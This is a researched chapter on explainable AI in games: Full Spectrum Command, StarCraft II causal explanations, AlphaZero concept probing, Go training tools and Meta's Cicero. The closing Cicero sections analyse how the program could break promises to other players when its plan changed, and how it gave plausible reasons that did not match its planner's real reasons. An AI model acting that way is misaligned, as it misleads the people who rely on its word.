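Full Spectrum Command was a training game for US Army captains who command a light infantry company. The university's Institute for Creative Technologies developed it with a commercial company, Quicksilver Software. The player commands about 120 soldiers in a virtual copy of an urban training site at Fort Benning, Georgia. The player gives each platoon a task for each phase of the mission, watches the battle from the captain's position on the ground, and then reviews a recording of it from any angle.

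The review includes a feature that van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso called "Explainable AI", or XAI, in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (2004). Core and colleagues credit them with coining the term, although van Lent was also one of Core's co-authors. The idea was older than the term. The 2004 paper cites MYCIN, Debrief and the Explainable Expert Systems project as its models.

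The player gives orders only to platoons, and the program has to turn them into actions for individual soldiers. For example, it splits an order to clear a building into two tasks, securing the perimeter and assaulting the building. It then divides the assault by floor and room, and gives each task to a smaller group of soldiers. Van Lent and colleagues worried that players who couldn't follow this process might feel that their orders had no effect, or blame the program for their own mistakes.

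The program kept a log of five kinds of event:

| Event | What the log recorded |
|---|---|
| A soldier fires | The weapon, range, shooter, target, chance of a hit and result |
| The player or program creates a unit | Its parent unit, size, leader, purpose and task |
| A unit changes | Its new formation, purpose, task or status |
| A unit receives a task | The task, its status and the larger task it belongs to |
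| A task changes | Its new status, such as complete |

A mission lasted 30 minutes to two hours and produced thousands or tens of thousands of these records. The explanation system used them to mark key moments on a timeline, such as casualties, a unit's first contact with the enemy, and the start and end of each platoon's task.

The player could stop the recording at any point, click on a friendly soldier and choose from five questions about that soldier's platoon. These covered its mission, the mission's status, how the platoon was organised, how many soldiers it had and how much ammunition was left.

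Suppose a player clicks on a soldier in 2nd Platoon and asks about the platoon's mission. The explanation system has followed the log up to that moment, so it can look up the platoon's current task, which is to clear a building. It then finds the task's two subtasks and puts their names into a prewritten sentence. The soldier answers that the mission is to clear the building by securing the perimeter and then assaulting the building. If the player asks about the mission's status, the soldier might answer that 1st Squad is securing the perimeter and 2nd Squad is waiting to begin the assault.

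These answers could show a player what had happened to an order, but none of the five questions began with "why". Van Lent and colleagues give an example of a question the system could not answer: "Why do I need to secure the perimeter before I assault the building?" The task code set the sequence of the two steps but did not include the reason for it. Swartout had found the same omission in the Digitalis Therapy Advisor. A captain in training would probably learn more from that reason than from the number of soldiers in the platoon.

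Early versions also answered questions about squads and smaller teams. The developers removed this feature partly to keep the player's attention on platoons, and partly because the answers revealed behaviour that had looked correct on the screen but did not follow Army doctrine. The explanations had exposed real faults, as Swartout's domain model had exposed the error about myxedema, but removing the explanations did not correct the faults.

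The Army Research Institute evaluated the game in 2003. Of the soldiers who used it, 60% thought it had high training value and 18% thought it had little or none. The results did not cover the explanations, so they don't show whether the answers helped anyone.

### Behaviour code without goals

The first version of the explanation system worked only with Full Spectrum Command. Its successor had separate modules for storing the simulation's data, looking up answers, managing the conversation and producing English. A developer could connect it to a new simulation by importing that simulation's data and writing a new list of questions.

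The team first connected the system to OneSAF, a large Army simulation, and to Full Spectrum Command. In one OneSAF task, a team of soldiers throws a grenade into a room before entering, to suppress enemy fire. The code listed the throw as a step before the entry but did not record its purpose. Gomboc, Solomon and colleagues report in *Design Recommendations to Support Automated Explanation and Tutoring* that the system therefore could not answer "Why did you throw a grenade into the room?" or suggest other ways to suppress enemy fire. With the data from the two simulations, it could answer questions about a soldier's health, location, weapons, task and target, but no "why" questions.

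Better logs would not have solved this problem, although the logs also had gaps. Full Spectrum Command recorded events but did not record positions at regular intervals, so the system often could not determine where a soldier was. The log could also be misleading. In one extract, the program created a task and updated it four times within two thousandths of a second. It was only filling in details, but an explanation that followed the log closely would suggest that the soldier kept changing his mind.

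Core and colleagues concluded that the work needed to add the missing reasons depends on how the simulation represents behaviour:

- **Plans.** If each action already has a goal, preconditions and effects, the explanation system can import them automatically.
- **Rules.** Someone has to label the parts of each rule by hand because, as Clancey had found with GUIDON, a rule does not show what each condition is for. One condition for firing a weapon may be that the soldier has ammunition, another may be that no friendly soldier is in the way, and a third may only stop the rule from running twice.
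- **Ordinary program code.** A military expert has to supply the missing goals, and a developer has to write a separate description of the behaviour and update it whenever the code changes.

The team's next simulation contained more of the information needed for explanations. The student played an Army captain who had to persuade a virtual doctor to move his clinic away from a planned attack. The doctor's physical actions had preconditions and effects, so the system could explain, for example, that he needed to remain neutral to run the clinic where it was. Importing these preconditions and effects revealed some bugs in them. Hundreds of rules governed the doctor's side of the conversation, but the team prepared explanations only for those about trust.

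In the sample conversation, the captain admits that an attack is coming, and the doctor refuses to move. Afterwards, an automated tutor tells the student to question the doctor about this moment. The student asks the doctor for his position on the negotiation, and he answers that it is over. That answer adds a question to the menu about why the negotiation failed. When the student asks it, the doctor says he no longer trusted the captain. The student can then ask whether the doctor's sense of shared goals changed, and why. That sense fell because the captain had committed himself to something the doctor did not want.

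This version could therefore answer "why" questions and a limited set of follow-ups. A developer had to write each of its 110 distinct questions, along with instructions for finding the answer. The team planned to evaluate the system with the Army Research Institute, but the 2006 paper reports no results from users.

### A causal model for StarCraft II

The developers of an Army simulation could in principle ask a military expert why soldiers throw a grenade first. Such reasons are harder to find with reinforcement learning, in which a program, or agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Nobody writes the agent's strategy, so there may be no expert who knows the reason for an action. Many of these agents are also "model-free", meaning they learn which action to take without learning how each action changes the world.

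In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), Madumal, Miller and colleagues built a separate causal model to explain a reinforcement learning agent. The agent played a simplified version of StarCraft II, a real-time game in which players construct buildings, train armies and attack each other. It had four actions: building a supply depot, building a barracks, training units and attacking. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, lists the model's nine variables: the numbers of workers, supply depots, barracks and friendly units, the health and location of those units, the enemy's location, and the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed.

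The researchers drew arrows between the variables by hand to show what affects what, and attached an action to each arrow. For instance, supply depots and barracks affect the number of friendly units when the agent trains units, and the number of units affects how much the agent destroys. While the agent was learning, a program estimated the size of each effect from the agent's recorded experience.

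To answer a "why" question, the model follows the arrows from the action to the final variables, which represent the agent's goals. If the chain is long, the answer includes only the first and last steps. A "why not" question requires a second chain, for the action the user expected. The model estimates the conditions that would favour that action, compares them with the present situation and reports only the differences.

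Suppose the agent builds a supply depot and a user asks why it did not build a barracks. The agent has 12 workers, one supply depot, two barracks and 22 units. The model calculates an alternative situation that differs only in having three supply depots. The answer is therefore that the agent preferred more supply depots because its goal is to destroy more units and buildings. This contrastive explanation is short, but it omits the number of friendly units, which links depots to destruction. A newcomer to the game might not be able to supply that link.

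The causal model is separate from the agent, so its design does not ensure that its explanations are faithful, as MYCIN's largely did. Madumal and colleagues tested the model by having it predict the agent's next action, and it was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II but only about 57% of the time in a simulation of a walking robot. Even a perfect score would show only that the model matched the agent's choices, since the agent could have made them for other reasons.

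The researchers then recruited 120 people online and divided them equally between four conditions. Participants watched five short clips of the agent playing and, except in the group without explanations, could ask "why" and "why not" questions about its actions. They then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one and a wrong prediction earned none.

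| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal model | 10.90 |
| Causal model with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Which variables the action would probably increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Participants who used the basic causal model scored significantly higher on predicting actions than those in the bottom two groups. If "I don't know" counts as wrong, they predicted about 5.5 of the eight actions correctly, compared with 4.2 for the group without explanations. Participants who used the more detailed version did not score significantly higher than either of the bottom two groups, so the extra detail may not have helped.

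Participants rated the causal explanations 0.7 to 1.0 points higher on a five-point scale than explanations that only listed variables, for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction. They did not report significantly better understanding, although their predictions were better. Compared with no explanation, the causal explanations rated significantly higher only for sufficient detail.

Participants also rated their trust in the agent, including how confident they were in it and how predictable, reliable and safe it seemed. None of these ratings differed significantly between the groups. Madumal and colleagues suggested that people might need more interaction to build trust, or that the agent might not be a trustworthy player. If the agent played badly, a good explanation should not have increased trust in it.

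The method's main weakness is that someone has to draw the arrows. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) learns them from recorded games instead, though experts still choose the variables. The paper also argues that attaching arrows to actions works poorly in games with many units. For example, an arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base is always there, because those units can only attack. Eight experienced strategy-game players tried the new system. They answered all eight prediction questions correctly with its explanations, and four of eight with a simpler method that scored the importance of each feature. The numbers are too small to show how large the advantage is.

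### Guessing an agent's goal

A user can predict an agent's next action without understanding its goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether users could identify agents' goals in the arcade game Ms. Pacman. They trained four agents, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 participants explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent had. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

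| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| A forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| A sentence describing its next action | 28.7% |
| A picture highlighting what most influenced its next action | 22.5% |

The two explanations that covered the agent's future did best. This makes sense because the same move can serve different goals. Ms. Pacman may turn left to reach a dot or to escape a ghost. The forecast helped mainly with the agent that was trying to lose a life, because that was the only agent with negative rewards. With the highlighted picture, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. The study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show how much participants could have worked out from the game alone.

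Participants were often confident when they were wrong. With the sentence about the next action, "very confident" answers were right only 21% of the time, compared with 29% for "unconfident" ones. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy with the video, where 60% of "very confident" answers and 31% of "unconfident" ones were right. When participants rated how well each explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal, the video scored 3.56 out of 5 and the sentence 3.50, so a developer who relied on these ratings would have thought the two almost equally good.

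## AlphaGo, AlphaZero and concepts read from a neural network

Even experts can struggle to work out why a learning program chose a particular move. The best-known case is from March 2016, when DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Go players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. Players rarely did this so early in a game because it helps the opponent take territory along the side. In an exhibit on Google Arts & Culture, the professional player Fan Hui writes that no experienced player would have chosen the move.

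### What AlphaGo could report about Move 37

AlphaGo combined search with two neural networks. A policy network proposed moves, and a value network predicted the winner. According to Google DeepMind, the program first learned from thousands of games between experts and then improved by playing against versions of itself. Because it had trained on human games, AlphaGo could estimate how likely a person was to play a given move. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that the estimate for Move 37 was 1 in 10,000.

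This number helps to explain why the move surprised people, but it counted against playing the move, because the search explored moves less if the policy network rated them unlikely. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move must therefore have had a very high action value, which is the search's estimate of how well a move will turn out. This estimate came partly from the value network and partly from quick simulated games that the program played to the end.

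AlphaGo could therefore show its estimated chance of winning after Move 37, compare it with the estimates for other moves it had examined, and give the line of play it predicted. It could not explain what was good about the stone on the fifth line, because nobody had labelled the parts of the value network that raised the estimate. Lee said afterwards that he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move convinced him it was creative. Like Kasparov's remark about Deep Blue's sense of danger, this is an opponent's impression and doesn't explain how the program found the move.

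### Testing a network for a human concept

To get more than a number out of such a network, researchers have to look at its activity, the values it calculates on the way to its output. Each layer of the network turns the numbers from the previous layer into new ones. AlphaZero's main network had 20 layers, each of which produced 16,384 numbers, 256 for each of the 64 squares on a chessboard.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether these numbers contain ideas that chess players use. AlphaZero, unlike AlphaGo, had never seen a human game, so the numbers might not have contained such ideas. The researchers defined a concept as a function that assigns a number to a position. For the bishop pair, the function returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. For mobility, it returns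 a score for how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. Many of the functions came from the handcrafted evaluation function of the engine Stockfish 8, and the researchers wrote another 116 themselves.

They then used a method called probing:

1. Take 100,000 positions from human games and calculate the concept's value, c, for each.
2. Run AlphaZero's network on the same positions and record the activity, z, at one layer.
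3. Find weights that predict the concept from the activity as a simple sum:

   c ≈ w<sub>1</sub>z<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>z<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>16,384</sub>z<sub>16,384</sub> + b

4. Test the prediction on 30,000 positions that played no part in choosing the weights.

The method chooses the probe's weights to minimize the squared errors plus a penalty for the total size of the weights. The penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe relies on a small part of the network's activity. The network doesn't change. For a concept with many possible values, a score of 1 means the probe predicts it perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average. For a yes-or-no concept, 0 means the probe does no better than tossing a coin.

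McGrath and colleagues repeated this for every concept, at every layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training. They also tried to predict each concept directly from the board, and from a network with random weights. If a probe does much better on the trained network than on either of these, AlphaZero's training must have made the concept easier to read.

### What a successful probe proves

A layer cannot contain any information about a position beyond what was already on the board. In the preprint of the same title, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) compare this to an encrypted photograph, which contains the same information as the original but is much harder to understand. A successful probe shows that the network has put the information in a form that a simple sum can extract. Once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 steps, the probe's result for Stockfish's total score rose above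 0.75 by the tenth layer.

Finding a concept with a probe does not show that the network uses it to choose moves. The probe might be detecting another pattern that usually appears with the concept, or the network might calculate the concept but make little use of it. Stockfish has a concept called imbalance, which concerns the combination of pieces each side has. McGrath and colleagues could read it from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last one, and it contributed almost nothing when they tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluations from a set of concepts.

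A direct test would change one concept in a position and nothing else, but chess concepts are too closely connected for that. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check.

A failed probe is also hard to interpret. The researchers could not read some concepts at all, and many of these concerned pawns. There are more pawns than any other kind of piece, so information about them may be spread over too many numbers for a probe with few weights to read. Some concepts also include a judgement, such as Stockfish's score for threats. If a probe predicts that score badly, AlphaZero's network may not be calculating threats, or it may be valuing them differently from Stockfish.

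A probe's reading is therefore weaker evidence of a program's reasons than the component scores in the backgammon program QBKG, which chose its moves by those scores. A probe could show that AlphaZero's move led to a safer king, but king safety might have had nothing to do with the choice.

### When the concepts appear

McGrath and colleagues followed AlphaZero through one million training steps. At each stage, they also fitted a formula, much like Shannon's, that predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from a weighted sum of human concepts. The weights showed which concepts were associated with a high evaluation at that stage.

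| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material and space began to help predict AlphaZero's evaluation. |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility began to help too, though only slightly. |
| About 32,000 | Probes for many concepts became much more accurate, and the weights for king safety, threats and mobility grew substantially. |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The network quickly came to prefer standard opening moves. |
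| 128,000 | The values of the pieces were close to those in chess books. |

Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought the version at 16,000 steps had only a crude understanding of what the pieces were worth, while the version at 32,000 steps, which won all 100 games between them, had a solid one. After that, he saw improvement mainly in king safety and in judging which attacks would succeed. His account agrees well with the probe results.

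In nearly all early recorded chess games, White began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and human players gradually tried more first moves over the centuries. AlphaZero, by contrast, began by giving every first move about the same probability and then narrowed its choice.

Training also produced preferences that may have no chess reason. In the Ruy Lopez opening, many experts consider two replies for Black, a knight move and a pawn move, equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Two of the networks gave the knight move a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the pawn move between 85% and 90%. If a user asked why one of these networks preferred the knight move, the true answer might be that its training happened to settle on that move.

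Human concepts also covered only part of what the network calculated. Most of the probes stopped improving after about the tenth layer, so the later layers were either choosing the move or calculating things the researchers had no concept for. When they searched for patterns without using human labels, they could not explain most of what they found in those layers.

### Looking ahead without a search

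The probes' mistakes were the first sign that the network itself looks ahead. In 12 positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score made some of its largest errors in White's favour, White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish keeps searching until an exchange is over, but AlphaZero's search may stop partway through, so its network has to account for the capture. A probe could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move.

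*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports stronger evidence from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design. The researchers turned off the program's search and tested the network that proposes moves on puzzles that are hard to solve without thinking ahead. One of their methods was activation patching, which replaces the activity in one part of a network with activity from a different chess position and measures how much the output changes. This network processes each square separately, so they could patch one square at a time. Patching the squares that pieces would move to later in the best line had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of current move. Some parts of the network also carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. In positions where the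 network had found a single best line, a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

Unlike a probe alone, patching can show that the network uses the information, because researchers change the network and observe the result. However, the 92% applies only to selected positions and does not mean that the network plans this way in every game. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The network also seemed to consider several lines at once, but its look-ahead varied greatly with the position.

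Looking ahead does not always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles in which the correct move ends up with only a small probability, and concludes that general preferences learned in training can override looking ahead. Both findings make such a program harder to explain, because a complete log of its search would miss the looking ahead that happens inside the network, and even a correct description of that process might not explain the move.

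### Searching for concepts that people lack

McGrath and colleagues could find only the concepts they had thought to look for. If Move 37 rested on an idea that no player had, there was no function to test for it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, therefore started from AlphaZero's choices. When AlphaZero searches a position, it chooses one line of play and rejects others. They assumed that it often does so because the chosen line has more of some concept, such as active pieces, and that this concept corresponds to a direction in the activity of one layer. A direction here is a list of weights, v, like those of a probe. The method looks for the v that

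minimises |v<sub>1</sub>| + |v<sub>2</sub>| + … + |v<sub>n</sub>|

such that v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> at every step t

Here z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> is the activity after t moves of the chosen line, z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> is the activity at the same point in a rejected line, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Minimising the total size of the weights keeps the concept simple. These inequalities also hold if every weight is zero, so a program needs a further rule, such as a minimum margin, to exclude that answer.

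In an invented case, a layer has only two numbers instead of thousands:

| | Chosen line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| After one move | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |
| After two moves | (4, 2) | (2, 5) |

The direction (1, 0) picks out the first number, which is higher in the chosen line both times, so it could represent something that AlphaZero chose moves to increase. The second number is higher in the rejected line both times, so the direction (0, 1) could represent something that AlphaZero chose moves to avoid. The method can find such concepts by reversing the inequality. Many directions fit a single pair of lines, so Schut and colleagues added rejected lines that branched off at later moves.

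Schut, Tomašev and colleagues first checked a version of the method on concepts that people had already labelled. Their 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, describes a test on chess puzzles that each illustrate a known strategic theme. When they pushed the network's activity slightly in the direction for a theme, the network solved more of that theme's puzzles. This is evidence that such directions can influence the choice of move.

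### Filtering out what is useless or already known

Many of the directions were useless or represented ideas that players already had. Schut and colleagues looked for advanced ideas by using only positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. They then applied two filters.

The first filter kept only concepts that could be taught to another network. For each concept, they collected positions that illustrated it and chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of them. They trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students trained this way improved faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Reaching the same level through ordinary self-play would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps.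 This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

The second filter tested whether each concept was new to people. Schut and colleagues ran the network on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. In the nineteenth layer, the activity for AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. They tried to rebuild each concept from the main directions in each set, and kept it only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, leaving fewer than 2% of the original concepts.

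The second test shows that a pattern is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Players might still know the idea but seldom get the chance to use it. Schut and colleagues accept that it is hard to judge whether a concept is new without a description of it in words, and their method does not provide one.

### Four grandmasters and their puzzles

The researchers then tried to teach the concepts to people. The four participants, named in the preprint, were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the strongest players in the world. Each player was given four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They first tried these puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's choices and the lines it had calculated, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.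 An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | +6 |
| **Total** | **13 of 52** | **24 of 52** | **+21** |

The 2025 paper gives the last player's final score as 7 of 15, but the improvement it reports is consistent only with 7 of 16. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

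One of the concepts shows what the grandmasters had to learn. In the first puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The bishop ended up on the same square, but Black's pawn had moved to h6 and weakened the king's defences. This mattered because in one line White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which leaves White better if the pawn is on h6 but lost if it isn't. In the second puzzle, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared to push a pawn away from its own king. The grandmaster called the pawn push "not natural".

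This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before studying AlphaZero's lines and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what the two examples have in common. They describe the concept roughly as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, which could describe much of good chess. They also measured how the concept related to known ones and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but these links don't define it.

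The results are encouraging but weak evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error (a measure of uncertainty in the average) of 0.12. That seems too low, because the usual formula gives at least 0.32 for eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles. The gain may well be real, but it is less certain than the paper suggests.

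The grandmasters also had no control group, although Schut and colleagues did compare a network taught the concepts with one that had studied random positions. The final puzzles might have been slightly easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random. The grandmasters might also have learned a general lesson, that AlphaZero's answer is often the move that looks wrong. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely with players who already look for unusual moves. A second group that studied AlphaZero's moves in the same number of unrelated positions could have shown whether the concepts added anything.

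The study scored the grandmasters on whether they chose AlphaZero's move, which may have hidden some learning. In their written comments on the final puzzles, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move but then chose another. They may have understood the idea but not trusted it enough to play the move.

Teaching by example let the researchers avoid a description that might have been wrong, and it suited players who had learned from puzzles all their lives, but it left each grandmaster to work out the idea alone. Michie's teaching test measures whether a machine's lesson helps more than studying the same data, but here the lesson consisted only of data. The grandmasters also could not try their own move and see how AlphaZero would refute it. Schut and colleagues suggest adding this option so that players can find out why AlphaZero rejected a move. Putting the concepts into words is a separate problem,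 which researchers have since tried to solve with language models.

### Go players before and after AI tools

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of their games. They used KataGo, a program much stronger than any person, to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after KataGo's own choice. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017.

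Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game, and their new moves got better. Before 2016, a new move scored on average 0.61 points lower on the study's quality index than other moves. Afterwards, the gap was only about 0.09 points.

The players seem to have learned something more general than the programs' moves, though memorising those moves may have contributed to their improvement. Shin and colleagues tested whether memorisation explained the improvement. Quality also rose among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It rose between moves 21 and 50, by which time 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred moves, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.

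These trends alone do not prove that the programs caused the improvement, but *Computers and chess masters* describes two studies that make it more likely. Choi and colleagues found that move quality stayed about the same until a free engine came out in early 2017, then rose by two percentage points in less than two years, with the largest gains among younger players. In the second study, Korean players without access to such programs during their army service did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

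Anyone could study the moves in AlphaGo's 2016 games against Lee, including Move 37, but in Choi and colleagues' data, players began to improve only after they could run a program themselves. Such a program doesn't explain its moves any more than AlphaGo did, but its users, unlike the grandmasters in Schut's study, can practice by trying any alternative move and immediately seeing the reply and the new chance of winning.

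Roycroft could also look up any position he liked, but he still did not master the two-bishop ending. The Go players had several advantages over him. They were professionals with years to practise, they already had names and principles for most of what they saw on the board, and they could discuss the programs' moves with one another. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* describes how these programs became standard tools for teaching and reviewing games. When a student reviews a game with a teacher, the teacher may explain the reason for a move the program provides.

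## Cicero and conversation in Diplomacy

Players of the board game Diplomacy can't get far without talking to each other. Chess and Go programs have no reason to talk to their opponents, because in those games one side's gain is always the other's loss. In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power before the First World War and compete for 34 regions called supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins outright. All units are equally strong, so a French army can't by itself push a German one out of Belgium, but it can if an English fleet supports the attack. Players therefore negotiate privately in pairs before submitting their orders, which all take effect at once. Agreements aren't binding, so England may promise its support and then send the fleet elsewhere.

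In 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, a program that played Diplomacy with people in ordinary English. A planner chose its moves, and a language model wrote its messages, which included offers, promises and reasons (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022).

### From a plan to a message

Cicero produced each message in six steps:

1. A neural network trained on human games estimated what each player would do, given the board and the conversations so far.
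2. A planner adjusted these estimates to give more weight to moves that would benefit the player making them.
3. The planner chose the moves for Cicero that had the best expected result against these predictions.
4. It also chose moves for the player who would receive the message. Among the moves that this player was likely to make, it took the ones that were best for Cicero.
5. The language model received both sets of moves, together called the intent, along with the board and the conversation. It then wrote a message to match.
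6. Filters discarded messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the intent or gave away too much.

The second step was necessary because a network that only imitates people is easy to manipulate. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. The network first predicted a 94% chance that England would ship an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, which England had not agreed to do, and the network now gave Belgium an 85% chance. In human games, such thanks usually follow a real agreement. The planner corrected the prediction by also considering whether the move was good for England.

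The language model was trained on almost 13 million messages from about 40,000 online games. Players had not recorded their plans, so another model labelled each message with the moves it implied. In a test of 126 situations, experts judged 93% of messages consistent with Cicero's plan when the language model was given an intent, compared with 83% when it was given the board but no intent.

In live games, a filter made up of 16 classifiers rejected 53% of Cicero's draft messages as likely nonsense. Another filter estimated how each of eight possible messages would change the recipient's moves and, if the choice mattered enough, dropped the three that were worst for Cicero.

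### An offer to England and the online games

In one of Bakhtin and colleagues' examples, Cicero plays France and is stuck in a fight with England. It offers to end the fight so that England can focus on Russia and France on Italy. The researchers compared its plans after three possible replies:

| England's reply | Cicero's plan |
|---|---|
| England will leave the English Channel if Cicero's fleet returns to the North Atlantic. | Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw. It withdraws its own fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. |
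| England refuses because it doesn't trust Cicero. | Cicero predicts a chance of about 90% that England will attack. It attacks Edinburgh and keeps its armies on the coast. |
| England will leave the Channel if Cicero moves its units out of Kiel and Holland. | Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies on the coast, because leaving Kiel and Holland would make it too vulnerable. |

The conversation therefore affected Cicero's moves as well as its messages. A user of the Program Enhancement Advisor could ask for another explanation but could not change the advice by objecting to it.

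Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The organisers did not tell the players that they were facing a program, and only one player mentioned suspecting it, in a chat after a game. Each round of negotiation lasted five minutes, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspected that this time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes.

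### The reasons in the messages

In a test game, Cicero played Austria and one of the researchers played Italy. The researcher asked whether to attack Turkey or head west. Cicero recommended a well-known attack on Turkey by sea, and added that it was especially strong because Turkey had committed heavily against Russia.

This is a plausible reason, but the intent that Cicero gave the language model contained only moves, not the planner's reasons for choosing them. The planner had compared expected scores from a neural network that had learned by playing against itself and was never given any conversation. The language model added the reason about Russia because people write such things in similar positions. Turkey's commitment may also have raised the expected score, but nothing in Cicero's design checked this. The message did not mention that the planner had picked Italy's moves partly for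 their value to Austria.

MYCIN answered WHY using the rule that had made it ask the question. A complete log of Cicero's run would contain its predictions, expected scores, intent and rejected messages, but no strategic reasons. A researcher could use the log to check whether a message matched the planned moves, but not to check the strategic reason given in the message. The problem was worse if a player asked about an earlier turn, because the language model could see the past orders and messages but not the predictions and scores behind those orders.

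Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged that the form of the intents limited Cicero's ability to explain its actions. Its language model was also bad at giving reasons. Brown and colleagues trained one of the 16 classifiers to catch poor justifications. They collected the openings of human messages up to a word such as "because", had a weak language model finish them, and trained the classifier to distinguish these endings from human ones. This could make Cicero's reasons more plausible but not more faithful, because the classifier learned to recognize human-like reasons, not the actual reasons for Cicero's moves.

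Cicero could also contradict its own advice. As Austria in another test game, it asked Italy to move an army to Venice, and Italy agreed. Cicero later wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice". When Italy pointed out that Cicero had suggested the move, Cicero replied that everything was fine and accepted Italy's offer of support elsewhere, but did not explain the change.

### When the plan changes after a promise

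Later events can make a promise false, unlike a rule trace, which describes steps that a program has already taken. Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and it played the latest version at the end of the turn. Suppose it told England that its fleet would withdraw, and a message from Italy then made an attack on England look better. Cicero might then attack, even though the promise matched its plan when it sent the message.

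The planner did have a slight preference for moves that fitted Cicero's conversations. It chose the moves with the highest value of

u + λ ln τ

where u is Cicero's expected share of the final score and τ is the probability that a person in its position would make those moves, given the board and the conversations. The weight λ was 0.003. Suppose τ is 60% for keeping the promise to England and 0.6% for breaking it. The second term then favours keeping it by 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014. Cicero would break the promise if this raised its expected share of the score by more than 1.4 percentage points. For comparison, the average share in a game with seven players is about 14%.

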